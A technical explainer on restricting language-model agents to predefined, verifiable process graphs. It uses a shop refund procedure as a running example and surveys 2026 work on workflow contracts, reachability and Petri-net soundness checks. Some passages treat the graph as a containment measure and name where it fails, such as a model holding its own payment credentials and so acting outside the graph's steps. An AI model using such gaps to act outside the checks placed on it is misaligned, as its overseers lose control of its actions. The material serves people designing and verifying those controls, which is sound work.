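# Constraining AI agents to verified process graphs: what can be proved and what it costs

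## What it means for a model to fill slots in a process graph

A language model agent is a program that lets a large language model act on other software. The model reads a request, calls tools such as a database query or a payment service, and reads the results. In a free agent, the model picks each action after seeing the result of the last one. In a process graph, a developer defines the steps and the permitted transitions in advance, ordinary software moves the run from step to step, and the model only supplies particular values, text or choices.

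Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, makes the same distinction in different terms. "Workflows" run models and tools along predefined code paths, while "agents" direct their own process. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. LangChain, which makes the LangGraph framework for building such graphs, defines the two terms in almost the same way in *Workflows and agents*.

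*Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) classifies processes by who carries out each activity and who orchestrates the process, that is, decides the order of the steps. A human, a rule-based system or an AI agent can fill either role. In a process graph with model-filled slots, rules fix the order and a model does some of the work. Because the order is fixed, engineers can analyse it before anything runs and prove, for example, that no run pays out money without approval. Constraining the model this way loses some capability, and researchers have begun to measure how much.

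### A refund procedure

Suppose an online shop wants a model to help with refund requests. Its procedure has eight steps.

| Step | Who does it | What it produces | Where the run goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| authenticate | code | the customer's identity | extract |
| extract | model | order number, item, reason | route |
| route | model | "eligible", "more information" or "ineligible" | propose, ask or reply |
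| ask | code, from a fixed template | a question and the customer's answer | extract |
| propose | model | a refund amount and a short justification | approve |
| approve | human | yes or no | pay or reply |
| pay | tool | a payment receipt | reply |
| reply | model | a message to the customer | end |

The ask step may run at most three times. The run goes to the reply step if the model returns "more information" a fourth time, if the case is ineligible, or if the approver refuses. For brevity, the example leaves out failed logins and crashed services.

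Customer service is a borderline case between the two arrangements. Anthropic lists it as a good use for free agents because it mixes conversation with action, but also notes that software can handle actions such as issuing a refund. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes two ways an agent can break policy in customer service. It can take a forbidden action, such as granting a change to a customer who does not qualify, or it can skip a required step, such as identification or confirmation, before an action that would otherwise be allowed. The refund graph prevents skipped steps. It does much less to prevent refunds to people who do not qualify, because a model judges eligibility in the route step and only the approver checks that judgement.

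*A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (Fournier and Limonad, 2026) distinguishes three levels of discretion a model can have. With task delegation, the model does the work inside a step. With routing delegation, it also picks the branch. With flow adaptation, an agent can recommend changes to the running process, such as skipping or adding a task. The refund procedure stops at routing delegation. The model works inside extract, propose and reply, and it picks the branch in route, but it cannot add or drop a step.

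### Nodes, guards and traces

Each step is a node, and each permitted transition between steps is an edge. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026), a tool for checking agent workflows before deployment, defines the workflow graph formally. The graph has a finite set of nodes *V*, a set of directed edges *E* ⊆ *V* × *V*, one entry node, a set of exit nodes, and labels that give the kind of each node and edge. A node can be a tool call, a model call, a router or a human step, among others. An edge can be direct, conditional, parallel or a loop. The refund procedure has eight nodes and ten edges.

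A slot is a place where a model supplies a value of a declared type. The type of the slot in `route` has exactly three values, while the slot in `reply` has the type "text", which allows almost anything.

A router is a step that selects which outgoing edge the run follows, whether code, a model or a person makes the choice, so the approve step is also a router. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a programming language for agent coordination in which every branch and loop must name the participant that decides it.

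A guard is a condition that must be true before the run may take an edge. The guard on the edge from route to ask requires that the model has returned "more information" and that fewer than three questions have been asked so far. The model's output determines only the first condition. Code keeps the count of questions in the run's state, a shared record that the steps read and update.

State and types matter because a graph's boxes and arrows leave out a good deal. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 issue reports from 13 agent frameworks and classed 783 as faults in workflow logic. Only about a quarter of these faults were visible in the shape of the graph. The rest depended on how the steps behave, as when two parallel steps write to the same state and one result silently disappears.

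A trace is the sequence of steps in one run, written *v*₀*v*₁…*vₙ*, where every consecutive pair is an edge of the graph. The shortest complete refund trace is authenticate, extract, route, reply. Guards rule out some paths that the edges allow, such as one that goes round the ask loop ten times.

Most of the properties worth proving are claims about all traces. A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as a payment without approval. A finite trace is enough to show a violation, because it contains the moment when pay ran with no "yes" before it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as the customer getting a reply. No finite trace can refute this, because the reply might still come at the next step. Chen and colleagues describe a research pipeline in which a "verify" step always handed control back to an "analyze" step. The run always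 looked like work in progress, and it had accumulated a bill of $47,000 before anyone noticed. The graph shows that the run would never end, since no edge leads out of the cycle, but watching the trace could not have established this.

Writers on agents often use "safety property" more loosely, to mean anything they would like to guarantee. Xavier and colleagues, for example, include reachability questions among their safety properties.

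### Treating the model as a black box

Nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model will write, so proofs about process graphs treat each model call as a black box that may return any value of its declared type. Let *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on be the types of the successive slots in a run. To prove a property, an engineer has to show that it holds for every choice of *x*₁ in *X*₁, *x*₂ in *X*₂, and so on, including values a sensible model would never return.

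In the proof in *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), the AI is literally a slot, a procedure with a name, inputs and a return type but no code inside. The proof checker, Dafny, must therefore allow for every value of that type. Program verification has long used this device under the name "havoc". Moon and Varshney contrast the proof with weaker evidence such as tests, which cover the inputs somebody tried, and statistical guarantees, which cover inputs from an assumed distribution. Because the proof covers every value of the return type, it still holds when the model is replaced, and it doesn't depend on the model's training or goals.

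We can prove in one line that the refund procedure makes no payment without approval. The only edge into pay comes from approve, and that edge's guard requires a "yes". Nothing that extract, route or propose returns can change the edge or its guard.

Proving a property that involves state usually requires induction. One example is the claim that the customer never gets more than three questions. The count starts at zero. Only the ask step raises it, by one, and the guard on the edge into ask requires a count below three. So if the count is at most three before a step, it is at most three afterwards, whichever label the model picks.

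The same reasoning explains why it is hard to prove things about a free agent. If we treat its model as a black box that may return any action from its toolset, the first action may be "pay". A good model would hardly ever do this, but the black-box method doesn't take into account how likely the model is to choose each action. We therefore can't prove anything about the order of the actions unless other software checks them.

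This pessimism also limits what can be proved about liveness, even inside a graph. Suppose the shop dropped its limit of three questions. The run could still reach reply from every step, so finishing would always remain possible, which is part of what workflow researchers call soundness. But nobody could prove that the run does finish, because a black box may return "more information" every time. With the limit in place, this can be proved, provided that each step eventually returns, though an approver on holiday can still delay the run.

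The graph's protection depends on two further assumptions. Software must check every answer against its declared type before the run continues, and every effect on the outside world must pass through the steps of the graph, a condition that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the model behind the extract step also has a password for the payment system, the proof about the pay step is still correct, but the model could make payments without going through that step.

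These guarantees cover only the order of actions, so the text a model produces can still be false. Suppose the extract step picks up the wrong order number, the route step labels the case "eligible", the propose step suggests refunding the price of a television for a returned kettle, and a tired approver clicks "yes". The pay step then runs with approval, as the proof guarantees. The model in the reply step could also tell a customer that the money is on its way after the approver has refused the refund, and no ordering property would fail. Bollig and colleagues treat human input as a black box, like model and tool calls, and state that their guarantees do not cover the correctness of model outputs or the overall success of the task. Xavier and colleagues, and Moon and Varshney, also explicitly exclude truthfulness.

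Code can check some facts about a value. It can enforce a rule that the refund may not exceed the price in the order record by comparing the two numbers, but it cannot determine whether the kettle really arrived broken. Moon and Varshney's method allows for conditions like this refund limit on an action's arguments.

### From workflow engines to LangGraph

The idea that whoever does the work should not control its order is much older than language models. Van der Aalst, in *The Application of Petri Nets to Workflow Management* (1998), places it in a longer history of moving common functions out of application programs. Developers moved data into database systems in the 1970s and user interaction into separate software in the 1980s, and business procedures followed in the 1990s. Until then, the program for one task triggered the program for the next, so changing a procedure meant changing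 the programs. Hollingsworth, in *The Workflow Reference Model* (1995), defined the alternative for an industry body as a system in which a computer representation of the workflow logic drives the order of execution. The workflow engine reads this representation and schedules the steps.

Van der Aalst argued for writing procedures as Petri nets, a mathematical notation from the 1960s, largely because analysts can then prove things about them. He thought workflow systems were suited to work whose procedure someone can define explicitly, such as insurance claims, but not to collaborative work, where people mainly communicate and share information. Anthropic gave similar advice a quarter of a century later on when to use an agent.

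Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) has since become a standard way of drawing such procedures, and engines such as Camunda execute the diagrams. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) explains that BPMN defines how work progresses, while different kinds of software may carry out the individual activities. A language model could therefore fill the slot for an activity. Fournier and Limonad point out that the fixed scripts inside the steps of older systems cannot handle unstructured input, and that the designer has to foresee every deviation from the normal path. A model in a slot helps with unstructured input, but not with deviations the designer didn't foresee.

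*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one of the early language model versions, treated a task as a state machine. For answering questions from a database, the states were Init, Observe, Solve, Verify, Error and End. Init always listed the tables, a successful SELECT query in Solve moved the run to Verify, and an error message moved it to Error. The transition function took the current state and the message history and returned the next state. It used string matching where possible and another model call otherwise, and a counter stopped runs that went on too long.

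*SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) represents standard operating procedures written in plain language as decision graphs. Each edge carries either an IF condition or the word ALWAYS, and the system offers the model only the function calls allowed at its current position in the graph. In a simulated household, the model sometimes picked up the desk lamp when the procedure told it to pick up the object to examine under the lamp. Picking something up was presumably a permitted call at that point, but the model chose the wrong object. Both teams reported success rates, on models that are now long out of date, and neither tried to prove anything about all possible runs.

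Graph frameworks have since made this arrangement common. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a practical shift towards "controllable orchestration", in which developers specify the transitions and models fill in local decisions. Chen and colleagues find that frameworks with different interfaces, from Python libraries to visual editors, all build the same underlying graph. In LangGraph, according to LangChain's *Graph API*, a normal edge always leads to the same next node, while a conditional edge calls a routing function that reads the state and returns the name of the node to run next.

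A LangGraph node is an ordinary function, though, so a developer can put an entire free agent inside one. Using the framework does not guarantee that a system is constrained or that its graph is well formed. LangChain describes compilation as a check on the graph's structure, for example for orphaned nodes, but Chen and colleagues cite a reported case in which LangGraph compiled a graph containing a node with no edges.

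## Turning a written policy into a graph with contracts on each step

The previous section gave the refund procedure as a finished table. A real shop would start from the written policy its staff already follow, and somebody would have to turn it into steps, edges and guards. Suppose the relevant part of the policy reads: "We refund items that come back within 30 days or turn out to be faulty. A refund never exceeds the price paid. A member of staff approves every refund." Later proofs concern only the graph, so they cannot catch a mistake in reading these three sentences, and that mistake will affect every run.

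### From the text to a frozen graph

*STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on trial at the bank BMO in which a language model drafts the graph before any case arrives. The model first breaks the policy into single rules, single actions and the routing between them, then groups the rules into bounded tasks. Each task becomes a node with its own extract from the policy and only the tools it needs. In the refund policy, the sentence about the price belongs to the "propose" step, the sentence about staff to the "approve" step, and the first sentence to the "route" step.

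The author next declares the outcomes each step may return. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 open-source agent programs call a model. One of its cases is STORM, a research assistant that has a model screen each topic a user enters. The model should answer "Yes." if the topic is acceptable, and otherwise "No." with a reason. The code only checks whether the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer approves the topic. For the refund procedure's route step, the author needs a rule that treats any reply matching none of the three labels as a failure, never as "eligible".

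For each choice, the author also decides whether code, a model or a person makes it. Luo and colleagues follow the principle that "the LLM owns local meaning while code owns control". A workable test is to give a choice to code if its condition can be written as a comparison of stored values. The shop's database holds the dates, so code can work out whether 30 days have passed. Whether a kettle is faulty depends on what the customer writes, so a model has to read the message. A payment is hard to reverse, which is a reason to let a person decide whether to make it. By this test, the refund procedure leaves too much to its model, because the model decides the whole question of eligibility in `route`. A stricter version would check the date condition in code and use the model only to judge whether the kettle is faulty.

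Policies differ in how much of their content belongs in the graph's structure. Kang and colleagues analysed three customer-service policies and found procedural requirements in all of them, but requirements about the order of several steps were common only in telecom (54%, against under 5% in airline and retail). Telecom troubleshooting follows sequences of diagnosis, instruction and verification, which need edges. Most airline and retail requirements are prerequisites for a single action, so the graph's author can write them as conditions on that action.

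Review comes last, and software can do part of it. Kang and colleagues' pipeline checks, among other things, that a run can reach every node and that every tool that changes data has an authorisation step. The researchers then compared the graph with the source policy by hand, checking which requests it covers, the order of prerequisites and the authorisations. After that they froze the graph, as Luo and colleagues also do, so that the version in use is the one a person reviewed. Freezing rules out graphs that a model writes during a case.

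*Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a compiler, ARTIC, that typically produced a first version of an industrial procedure in under five minutes for less than $3. Human review probably costs more, but Luo and colleagues have not measured how much effort it takes to write a graph or to update it when the policy changes.

### Coarse and fine steps

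A process graph needs enough separate steps to express the properties an engineer wants to prove. If approval and payment share one step, for example, the graph can't show that approval comes first. A graph with a single node for "handle the refund" would be valid, but nobody could prove anything useful about it.

Beyond that minimum, small steps make the model's task easier. Xu and colleagues give the example of a hospital procedure that sends a patient to complex care after a high risk score or a recent acute episode. A model given the whole text may read "or" as "and". It may also rely on the referring doctor's request for chronic care and overlook the evidence of a recent episode. ARTIC uses three separate steps to compute the risk score, check eligibility for complex care and check eligibility for chronic care. The second step is not given the doctor's request, and the edges of the graph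 implement the "or". Luo and colleagues likewise found their system less reliable when every node received the full policy.

At each additional boundary, the system must record an intermediate result and pass it on, and anything missing from that result is lost to the next step. ARTIC uses rough estimates to weigh this drawback against the demands on each step. For each step, it estimates the number of branches in the instructions, the amount of text the model must keep in view, and the size of the results that must survive if the system shortens its context. It compares these estimates with the total size of the intermediate results.

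Errors also accumulate across steps. Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) point out in *GraphFlow* that ten independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed in only about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). On the same assumption, splitting a step that succeeds 90% of the time into two improves reliability only if each half succeeds at least about 95% of the time (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

Some steps gain little from splitting. In one procedure that Xu and colleagues tested, the reader must judge whether a mismatch between a firm's name and its website is a typing error or a sign of fabrication. ARTIC can isolate that question and supply the right inputs, but the answer still depends on the model's judgement.

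### Preconditions and postconditions

A contract states what must be true before a step starts (its precondition) and what must be true when it ends (its postcondition). The standard notation is {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, which means that if *P* is true when step *C* starts, *Q* is true when it ends. For ordinary code, an engineer can often prove this by examining *C*. A model call has no comparable code to examine, so its postcondition is guaranteed only where the surrounding program checks it, as Weng and colleagues explain.

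The extract and propose steps of the refund procedure have the route step between them, so the example needs three contracts.

| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| extract | The customer's identity is known, and there is a message to read | The order number is missing or belongs to this customer; the item is missing or appears in that order |
| route | The same as extract's postcondition | The label is one of the three; the order number and item are unchanged; if the label is "eligible", neither is missing |
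| propose | The order number and item are valid, and the label is "eligible" | The amount is above zero and no higher than the price paid; there is a justification |

Contracts become useful when they fit together. Morris and colleagues require, for every edge from a step *u* to a step *v* and every state *σ* of the run, that

Ensures*ᵤ*(*σ*) ⇒ Requires*ᵥ*(*σ*).

Whatever *u* guarantees when it finishes must be enough for *v* to start. If the edge has a guard, the engineer may use it as an extra premise.

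In the refund procedure, the rule catches a likely mistake. Suppose the first draft of route guaranteed only that the label is one of the three. The edge from extract to route would pass, since the two conditions are identical, but the edge from route to propose would fail. A black box may return "eligible" for a message in which extract found no order number, and propose would then start with nothing to refund. A line of code can fix this by changing "eligible" to "more information" whenever the order number or item is missing. Route must also guarantee that it leaves both fields unchanged, because otherwise nothing would ensure that the facts extract established still hold when propose starts.

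The rule applies to every incoming edge. A run can enter the extract step from authenticate or ask, and both must supply a known customer and a message. Xu and colleagues build a similar check into ARTIC for procedures in which only one of two branches fetches a medical record, but a later step shared by both assumes the record is there.

An author can enforce the same condition more or less firmly. Weng and colleagues distinguish constraints stated only in the prompt, constraints checked by code, and constraints the model cannot violate because it lacks the capability. The prompt for the propose step might include an instruction to keep the refund within the price paid. Code might reject any refund above that price. Or, if the shop gave only full refunds, the author could remove the slot for the amount and have code look up the price.

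A program can check its model calls without enforcing a sufficient contract on them. Weng and colleagues had AI agents derive, without seeing the code, the constraints that each model call in their sample should satisfy, and human reviewers checked the result. The code checked something both before and after the call in 82% of cases, but only 5.3% satisfied their whole expected contract. Typically, the code checked the form of a reply but not its meaning, although the program depended on both. The 5.3% figure depends on what the researchers thought each call needed, and their own screening found that 83% of the gaps posed no exploitable threat. Even so, an auditor who only counted checks would have greatly overestimated how many calls met their contracts.

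The composition rule also doesn't cover interactions between runs that share something. Suppose a customer files two refund requests for the same kettle. In each run, propose suggests the full price, which is within the limit, and an approver clicks "yes". Every contract in the table holds in both runs, but the shop pays twice. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) addresses this by adding to each step's contract an estimate of what the step will draw from any shared pool. A shop could use a simpler fix, giving pay a precondition that the amount does not exceed what remains refundable on the item. The software would check this and reserve the amount in one indivisible operation. A postcondition on pay would be checked only after the money had left.

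### GraphFlow

Morris and colleagues at the healthcare software company MedFlow designed GraphFlow so that the diagram people review is also the specification the computer executes. Each node sits in a lane, as in an ordinary swimlane chart, but here the lane also shows whether a verifier can reason about the node or has to treat it as an assumption. Nodes in the lanes for external systems, people and AI are assumptions. The software records what those nodes return and can check it against a contract at run time, but nobody claims to have proved it correct.

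The "verified core" allows only diagrams that are acyclic, meaning that no path returns to an earlier step, and sequential, meaning that no two branches run in parallel. GraphFlow's compiler is to generate code from these diagrams together with proof obligations, including the composition rule for every edge, and a proof assistant must accept them before the automation enters a shared library. The central theorem is that if the precondition holds at the start and the run finishes, the postcondition holds at the end. This is partial correctness, so it does not guarantee that the run finishes. The theorem assumes that every action the automation uses is deterministic and satisfies its own contract.

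The refund procedure would not qualify, because its ask step loops back to extract. Even without the loop, its four model steps, the approver and the payment service would be outside the verified lanes. An engineer could have a small acyclic part proved separately, such as the calculation of the amount that remains refundable. GraphFlow would run the full procedure in its other mode, which allows loops and retries. That mode also logs each outcome so that engineers can replay a run.

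An early prototype handled orders for cognitive testing at three clinics during 2025. Of 8,728 runs, 8,473 (97.08%) completed. As Morris and colleagues state, this figure is no evidence for verification, because the prototype lacked the verified core. A run counted as completed if one call to the clinic's health-record system, to create the first order, succeeded. The clinical steps after that were not counted. The completion rate varied from 88.90% to 100% between clinics, and most failures came from causes such as missing permissions and duplicated patient records. The pilot also provides little evidence about model-filled steps, because the published diagram of the pathway has lanes for patients, staff, providers, MedFlow and the record system, but none for AI.

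### Lean4Agent

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running a check on contracts. It models workflows in Lean 4, a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs, and divides the work into three layers.

The first layer checks the structure for unreachable nodes, mismatched types and steps that read a variable no earlier step has written. In one example, four parallel searches each save a result, but no step collects the results, so the step that should merge them has nothing to read.

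The second layer checks contracts. A model reads each step's instructions and writes down the step's preconditions and postconditions, and Lean then verifies that earlier steps establish every precondition. This check exposed a flaw in a software-repair workflow, whose final step had to verify a fix using evidence from previous steps but had no access to the earlier conversation.

Since nobody can prove that a model meets its postcondition, the second layer assumes that from every state satisfying a step's precondition, the model *can* produce a next state that satisfies the postcondition. This assumption, named *LLMExec*, is much weaker than assuming that the model *will* do so. A model that extracts the right order number once in a hundred attempts satisfies it. Chaining the assumption along a path shows only that at least one run exists in which every step succeeds, not how often such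 a run occurs. The black-box proofs in the previous section, by contrast, cover every value the model might return.

In a workflow that passes, each step therefore needs only what earlier steps were supposed to deliver. A workflow that fails the check may require its model to do something close to impossible. The third layer examines the records of actual runs to see whether the postconditions held, using Lean or other code where possible and a model as judge elsewhere. Code could check 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions in the tested workflows.

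Wang and colleagues tested whether workflows that pass the second layer perform better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write a pool of workflows for each of two benchmarks, randomly picked three that passed and three that failed from each pool, and ran them with five models. On 50 hard software-repair problems, the passing workflows solved 58.27% on average and the failing ones 43.47%, a difference of 14.80 points. On 100 questions about AI papers, the difference was 9.07 points.

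Comparing three workflows with three others gives a small sample, and the workflows that passed may also be better written in other ways. The repair experiments are more convincing because they change only the defect that the check found. When the researchers gave the steps of the software-repair workflow access to the earlier conversation, its score rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5. On the paper questions, passing the reasons for each judgement to the final step raised one workflow's score from 22% to 43%. These experiments cover only two workflows, but they suggest that contract checks find defects that affect performance.

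A model wrote the contracts, so the researchers checked all 1,460 by hand. They found errors in 36 (2.47%), nearly all of them conditions that were too permissive, and correcting them changed no verdict. This shows that the conditions matched the workflow's own instructions. The check doesn't cover whether those instructions match what somebody wanted, and Wang and colleagues say that their formal reasoning begins only once the specification exists.

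### A correct graph of a misread policy

Suppose the person or model drafting the refund graph makes the same mistake as in the hospital example and reads "within 30 days or faulty" as "within 30 days and faulty". The resulting graph has no structural defect, since its contracts are compatible, it never pays without approval, and every run ends. But it will always deny a refund to a customer who returns an unopened kettle after ten days, even though the policy allows one.

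*COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026) is a compiler that turns written instructions into graphs. A model first extracts a tree of steps and branches from the text, and ordinary code then converts the tree into a graph. Wang, Zheng and Wei prove that the conversion preserves every path exactly, so the graph contains only paths the policy permits, provided that the tree does. No check on the graph's shape can establish that the tree matches the policy, because that depends on what the text means.

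In Wang, Zheng and Wei's experiments, an automatic audit accepted all 120 graphs the compiler produced and rejected all 600 copies the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Yet success fell by four points in the airline scenario, the only one of seven where results got worse. One task required the agent to cancel every qualifying reservation, but runs under the graph often cancelled only one. The researchers attribute the losses to the workflow, which did not represent repeated cancellations or the policy's conditions for refusing a request or transferring the customer.

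*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three ways a translation can go wrong: it can omit a clause, add a rule the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. These errors call for different kinds of review. To find omissions, a reviewer can go through the policy sentence by sentence and note which step or guard carries out each one. If the sentence about the price limit has no step or guard noted next to it, the translation has left it out.

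Invented and misstated rules are easier to find by translating each formal rule back into plain language and comparing it with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this on rules about who may access which records. A model found 94.6% of 650 errors the researchers had inserted, such as a wrong actor or a permission turned into a prohibition, and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the correct rules. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and this method cannot find rules missing from the formal version because there is nothing to translate back.

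Test cases work if somebody chooses them well. For the misread refund policy there are four combinations.

| Within 30 days | Faulty | Correct outcome | Outcome in the misread graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | eligible | eligible |
| yes | no | eligible | ineligible |
| no | yes | eligible | ineligible |
| no | no | ineligible | ineligible |

Testing only an obviously good claim and an obviously bad one would cover the first and last rows and reveal no error. Xu and colleagues therefore generate cases in which changing a single condition changes the expected result, which here produces the two middle rows. Models then work through each case once with the original text and once with the graph, and a difference between the results points to the faulty condition. In the hospital procedure, this exposed a graph that checked whether a referral existed but not whether it came from someone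 entitled to make one. ARTIC's task resolution rate fell by 16 percentage points when the researchers switched off its validation of the translation.

Such dry runs can still miss an error if the models make the same assumption in both readings. For example, the refund policy does not state whether the 30 days run from purchase or from delivery. A model might assume delivery each time, and the two runs would agree. Only somebody at the shop can settle the question, for instance by deciding whether to refund a kettle that the customer bought 35 days ago and received 28 days ago.

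## Proving that every run can finish

Once the shop has decided what its policy means and frozen the refund graph, software can check whether a run could get stuck and never give the customer an answer. In a deadlock, the run has not reached the end but has no next step. In a livelock, the run can keep taking steps but can no longer reach the end.

### Searching the graph forwards and backwards

For a graph that does one thing at a time, two searches find these faults. The forward search starts at the entry node, follows the edges and marks every node it comes to. The backward search starts at the exit nodes and follows the edges in reverse, so it marks every node that has a path to an exit. Agentproof, the checking tool that Xavier and colleagues built, requires that

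Reach(*s*) ⊆ RevReach(*F*),

where *s* is the entry node and *F* is the set of exit nodes. If the forward search marks a node and the backward search doesn't, a run can get to that node and then never finish. A node like this is a dead end if it has no outgoing edges. If it has some, they lead only to dead ends or into cycles with no way out.

In the refund procedure, the entry node is authenticate and the only exit node is reply. The searches mark the nodes in this order.

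| Edges from the start of the search | Forward from authenticate | Backward from reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | authenticate | reply |
| 1 | extract | route, approve, pay |
| 2 | route | extract, propose |
| 3 | ask, propose, reply | authenticate, ask |
| 4 | approve | – |
| 5 | pay | – |

Both searches mark all eight nodes, so the procedure passes. If the developer forgets the edge from pay to reply, the forward search still marks all eight nodes, but the backward search does not mark pay. The shop would refund the money, and the run would then stop without a message to the customer.

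A livelock is harder to spot by eye. Suppose the developer adds two steps for faulty items, one that requests a photo and one that inspects it. An unclear photo sends the run back to the request, but the developer forgets to add an edge for a clear photo. Both steps have an outgoing edge, so a search for dead ends misses the loop. The backward search marks neither step, because no edge leads from the pair to the rest of the procedure.

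Each search handles every node and edge at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to |*V*| + |*E*|, the number of nodes plus edges. The number of paths can grow much faster. Twenty two-way choices in a row create more than a million paths (2²⁰) in a graph of only about 60 nodes. The searches can cover all of these paths quickly because they don't list them one by one.

Both searches ignore guards and treat every edge as usable. This is safe for proving that something bad never happens, because the searches cover every path a real run can take. But it can hide a failure to finish. Suppose the shop adds a second approver for large refunds, and the developer sends amounts under £100 from approve to pay and amounts over £100 to the second approver. The graph passes both searches, but a run with an approved refund of exactly £100 gets stuck at approve because neither guard covers that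 amount.

To rule this out, the engineer has to show that at every node short of the exit, at least one outgoing guard is true in every state the run could be in:

*g*₁ ∨ *g*₂ ∨ … ∨ *gₙ*.

Here the condition "under £100 or over £100" is false at £100, and the propose step is a black box that may return this amount. Ruling out livelocks takes more work, because the engineer first splits nodes by the values that the guards depend on and then searches the larger graph. The approve node becomes three nodes, for amounts under, over and exactly £100.

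### Agentproof

Agentproof extracts its graph from a program written with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit. Xavier and colleagues regard this extraction as their main contribution, since the search algorithms are standard. LangGraph developers list nodes and edges explicitly, but CrewAI developers write a list of tasks and a process mode, so the tool has to infer the edges from these.

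When a check fails, Agentproof reports a witness trace, a concrete path to the fault. In one example, an assistant sorts incoming emails into urgent and normal, drafts an answer and sends it. The developer has added a drafting step for normal emails but forgotten to connect it to the sending step. The witness trace runs from the start through the sorting step to the unconnected drafting step. Testing would reveal this fault only if someone happened to try a normal email.

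Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes that they had written themselves, and found structural defects in five. Two had dead ends, and in a third, a group of brainstorming agents took turns endlessly. The other two defects, a router with unconditional edges and a tool step that declared no tools, would not alone prevent a run from finishing. The researchers note that these results don't show how often real workflows are faulty, because they deliberately included known mistakes. Agentproof also checks for approval steps and rules about order, which are covered later.

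The structural checks took about 4 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 1,000 nodes and 105 milliseconds on one of 5,000, so they took about 26 times as long on a graph with five times as many nodes. Xavier and colleagues attribute this to two other checks that scan the edges inefficiently. The time is negligible for graphs the size of the refund procedure.

A passed check is a proof about the extracted graph, so it applies to the program only if the extraction is correct. The tool recovered every node and edge in 27 small test cases. Xavier and colleagues built these cases from simplified stand-ins for the frameworks and have not measured how well extraction works across the variety of real code.

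### Tokens and soundness

Naming a single node is enough to describe where a run is, unless two steps can run in parallel. Petri nets, the notation that van der Aalst recommended for workflows, handle parallel steps by using tokens to mark every point the run has reached.

A Petri net has places, usually drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as boxes. Arrows connect places to transitions and transitions to places. Places hold tokens, and a transition can fire when each of its input places holds at least one token. Firing removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. The distribution of tokens over the places is called a marking, and it serves the same purpose as the current node did before.

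A workflow net is a Petri net with one initial place that no arrow enters, one final place that no arrow leaves, and every other place and transition on a path between the two. A run starts with a single token in the initial place. Each step of a procedure becomes a transition. If two transitions share an input place with one token in it, only one of them can fire, which represents a choice. A transition with two output places starts two parallel branches, and a transition with two input places cannot fire until both branches have reached it.

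Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025), in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*, give the usual definition of soundness, which has three conditions:

- Option to complete: from every marking that a run can reach, it can still reach the final marking, with one token in the final place and none anywhere else.
- Proper completion: when a token arrives in the final place, no tokens remain elsewhere.
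- No dead transitions: for every transition, a run can reach some marking in which it can fire.

Suppose the refund shop wants to check each eligible case before proposing an amount. It checks the purchase record for unopened items and the customer's photo for faulty ones. The author has the router pick one of the two checks but makes the propose step wait for both. The net for this part of the procedure has four places and three transitions.

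| Transition | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| check purchase | start | purchase checked |
| check photo | start | photo checked |
| propose | purchase checked and photo checked | end |

The run starts with a token in "start". If the router picks the purchase check, the token moves to "purchase checked". Propose needs a token there and another in "photo checked", but the run has only one token, so it is deadlocked. The same happens if the router picks the photo check. The net therefore has no option to complete, and propose is a dead transition.

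The forward and backward searches would find nothing wrong. In the plain graph, edges lead from the router to each check, from each check to propose, and from propose to the end, so every node lies on a path from entry to exit. An edge into propose doesn't show whether propose needs one of its predecessors or all of them. Agentproof labels parallel edges, but its reachability checks treat all edges alike, so it would pass this workflow.

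The right repair depends on what the author meant. If each case needs only one check, propose should accept a token from either place. If every case needs both, the choice should become a parallel split that puts a token in each branch.

Combining the two repairs creates a different fault. If the split is parallel and the propose step accepts either token, propose runs once after each check finishes. The approver may then see the same refund twice, and the shop may pay it twice. In the net, one token reaches "end" while another is still in progress, so proper completion fails. Chen and colleagues found this fault in the open-source project SurfSense, where a step meant to wait for two branches ran once for each. They also found it in NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, where such a step had four incoming edges and ran repeatedly.

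Professional designers of business processes make such mistakes too. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (Blondin, Finkel and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which more than 20% of the process models in a reference collection from the software company SAP had flaws such as deadlocks and livelocks.

### How hard soundness is to decide

One way to check soundness is to list every marking that a run can reach, treat each marking as a node, and run the forward and backward searches on the resulting graph. But the number of markings can be very large. If twenty checks run in parallel and each is either pending or done, there are more than a million combinations. The kind of net determines how much of this listing an algorithm can avoid.

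| Kind of workflow net | Difficulty of deciding soundness |
|---|---|
| No parallel branches | linear time |
| Free-choice | polynomial time |
| Safe and without loops | coNP-complete |
| Safe | PSPACE-complete |
| Any workflow net | EXPSPACE-complete |
| With cancellation | undecidable |

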